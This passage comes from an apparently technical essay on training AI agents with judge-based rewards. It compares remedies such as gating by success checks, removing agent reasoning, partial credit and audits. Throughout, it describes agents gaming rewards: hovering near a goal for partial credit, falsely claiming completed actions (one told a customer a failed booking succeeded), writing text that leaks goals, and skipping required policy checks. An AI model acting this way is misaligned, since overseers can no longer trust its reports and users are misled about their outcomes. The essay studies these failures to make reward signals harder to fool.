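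*AgentBrew* removes the agent's reasoning, which may contain false claims of progress, before a model infers the task. The prompt also requires that the inferred instruction describe the outcome and that every claim in it be supported by an operation that succeeded. For the hovering robot, the inferred instruction might be "carry the red mug to the sink and back", which isn't on the judge's list.

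The test of the method used Notion, an application for notes and databases. Training on the inferred instructions gave 14.2% accuracy, compared with 7.1% for the original ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of 28 tasks, so the difference is probably two tasks. The difference also reflects the whole change from original to inferred instructions, so it doesn't show how much removing the reasoning contributed.

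*AgentBrew* keeps the tool calls, which contain text the agent wrote. An agent told to find the cheapest flight to Oslo may type exactly that into a search box and then stop. File names, page titles and notes can also reveal an instruction. A program can replace a search query with the results it produced, and call a file "file 3" unless the instruction specifies its name, but it can't remove the text of an email if writing the email was the task.

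A trainer can check whether the agent's writing leaks its goal by showing the judge only that text, without any other actions or responses. High accuracy doesn't prove a leak, because an email written as an honest part of the task also reveals its purpose, so failed attempts are more informative. If the judge identifies their goals from the text alone, the agent is being rewarded for writing about goals it didn't achieve. The trainer should repeat this test during training, since the policy may learn to write more.

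Removing the agent's words can also remove useful evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human ones on 931 records of agents operating Android phones. When the judge saw three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% but left Qwen2.5-VL-72B's unchanged at 83.8%. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results that show a larger loss. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, judges looking for agents that had cheated caught 62% of cases with the reasoning and 44% without it.

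### Judges that credit failed attempts

Judges asked whether the task succeeded, the obvious remedy for hovering, also pass failures. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and judge in a simulated customer-service test, where the final state of a database showed which attempts had actually succeeded. The paper compared a general set of criteria with a set that a model had revised after seeing its mistakes on labelled attempts. The last column is the difference between the two pass rates, which determines how much an agent can learn from a judge.

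| Judge's instructions | Successes passed, of 10 | Failures passed, of 52 | Difference in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General criteria | 2 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Revised criteria | 2 | 6 | 0.08 |
| General criteria and four labelled examples | 3 | 17 | −0.03 |

The revised criteria cut false passes by a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly half. In one of the three attempts that account for the reduction, the agent told the customer that the booking was successful after the booking tool had returned the error "payment amount does not add up". On a simulated shopping task, the revised criteria barely helped, passing 22 of 47 failures instead of 23. The judge was small and the test contained only ten successes, so the exact rates are uncertain.

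Larger judges have a similar weakness. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service records from eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't. Advani asked five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell such cases from real successes. None had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even with the full task specification. Confident phrases about completion raised the judges' scores by 0.27 to 0.36, whatever the outcome. Some prompts left out the closing message or everything the agent had said, but this didn't make the judges reliable.

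Advani reports an even lower AUROC of 0.54 on records of calls to personal apps, where the judges favoured longer sequences of actions. But both groups in that comparison were failed attempts, and they differed only in whether the agent admitted failure, so a judge that correctly rejected every attempt would have scored 0.5.

Visual judges of robots make the same kind of error. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, reports that one vision-language model marked 61 of 101 failed runs as successful. It also reports that when such errors entered training through a learned reward model, task success rose by 10.2 points, but failures with the wrong object rose by 10.9 points. When the reward was the simulator's completion signal, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which was not significant.

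### Partial credit

The hovering robot earns a reward for doing part of its task. In an older paper, *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) tested how such rewards affect learning. They trained agents in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with instructions from game forums. To avoid the errors of a real language model, they used a program that compared the agent's behaviour with prepared examples for each instruction. The right action in the wrong place, for instance, counted as a partial match.

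All the agents in the table also received the game's reward and a bonus for reaching new situations. The learning score is higher if an agent wins earlier and more often during training.

| Extra reward for following instructions | Learning score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only, in the right order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matches at half reward, in the right order | 0.183 | 73% |
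| Partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 17% |

A reward model trained on real clips did about as badly as the last of these, scoring 0.069. When instructions could be rewarded in any order, agents kept collecting the reward for the final one, walking to the door, without first fetching the key that opened it. In theory, the extra reward didn't change the best policy, but many agents never found that policy.

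These agents could already solve the rooms without instructions. Without the bonus for new situations, agents failed in every room unless they also received the reward for full matches. Huang and colleagues didn't test partial credit on agents without the bonus, which might have benefited more from it. Their results therefore don't rule out rewarding a robot for approaching the sink when it can't yet lift a mug, but they show the danger of continuing to reward that approach.

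### Testing the remedies

This table applies several remedies to the four attempts, again with illustrative numbers. It assumes that the success check is always right.

| Reward | Puts mug in sink | Moves tap, then puts mug in sink | Hovers and leaves | Stays at dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification alone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Identification × success | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Success + 0.1 × identification | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
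| Options for unfinished attempts | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Judge sees only the final state | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Agent's words removed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Audit of 10% of attempts, failures get 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Multiplying by success (1 or 0) removes the reward for hovering. But the robot that moved the tap now gets the average of the other three rewards, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from a completed task. Adding the two rewards solves this, because every success then gets a higher reward than any failure. The small bonus can still make GRPO reinforce a failed attempt when no attempt in a group succeeds. In a group with only the hovering robot and the idle one, dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 0.09 and 0.03 into advantages of +1 and −1. Giving the bonus only to successful attempts avoids this, but then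 a group with no successes provides no signal.

Both versions depend on the check's accuracy. If it passed 60% of hovering attempts, about the rate at which the visual judge passed failures (61 of 101), the gated reward for hovering would average 0.54, more than the robot gets for moving the tap and finishing the job. A stricter check can reject real successes. In one robot task covered by *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a judge wrongly passed 26.1% of failures. Optimising its instruction on three demonstrations reduced this to 0% on the same clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of successes.

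Another remedy is to add options such as "tried to put the red mug in the sink but did not finish" and reward only the probability of the finished version. Every instruction on the list needs an unfinished counterpart, because a single one would reveal the true instruction. The judge can then identify both the goal and whether the robot achieved it in one answer. But if the judge fails to detect that the robot left with the mug, hovering earns 0.90 again.

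Showing the judge only the final state helps with both mistakes in this example, because the judge sees neither the hovering nor the hand on the tap. But the judge also loses the evidence that the robot wasn't trying to wash the mug, so even the straightforward success gets a lower reward. In Wang and colleagues' phone study, judges that saw only the final screen and its list of interface elements agreed with people on 76.4% to 83.8% of attempts, depending on the model. With up to 48 screenshots from the whole attempt, agreement was 84.9% to 90.9%. A judge should therefore see both the record of the attempt and the final state.

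Removing the agent's words changes nothing here because the robot hovers silently. It is still necessary for agents that write.

Occasional audits are also a weak deterrent. If one attempt in ten were audited, the penalty for each failure found would have to exceed 5.6 to make hovering worth less than an idle attempt that escapes the penalty. Such large, rare penalties would make the reward very noisy. Audits are better used to measure how often the judge and the success check are wrong on the current policy's behaviour, since a judge calibrated before training may not stay calibrated.

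### What identification adds to a reliable success check

A program that can reliably tell whether the red mug is in the sink already penalises hovering, idleness and taking only the blue mug. Goal identification can also penalise behaviour that passes this check but suggests another goal, such as putting both mugs in the sink. A more precise check could catch that too, but someone would have to anticipate the behaviour.

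Advani cites Cao and colleagues (2026), who found that 27% to 78% of reported successes in a customer-service benchmark broke the required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. Identification would miss most of these violations, just as the success checks did. An agent that issues a refund without checking whether the customer is entitled to one still looks like an agent issuing a refund. The judge could notice the violation only if the list of goals distinguished "issue the refund" from "check the policy, then issue the refund if it allows one".

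Identification may be more useful when the success check is a learned model that confuses similar objects. Including an answer option that names the wrong object would test directly for the error that increased in the robot experiment, but no one appears to have tested whether this would prevent the error. Identification also gives failed attempts different rewards when a success check gives them all zero, but Huang and colleagues' results are a reason to phase that signal out once the agent begins to succeed.

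When a reliable check of task completion is available and nobody needs to read the robot's intentions, identification may be more useful as a diagnostic than as a reward. The trainer can review attempts where the judge and the check disagree. If the robot completed its task but the judge chose another instruction, either the robot did something unnecessary or the judge misread a sensible action, such as moving the tap. If the judge confidently chose the right instruction but the robot failed the check, the policy may be learning to look as if it is doing the task.
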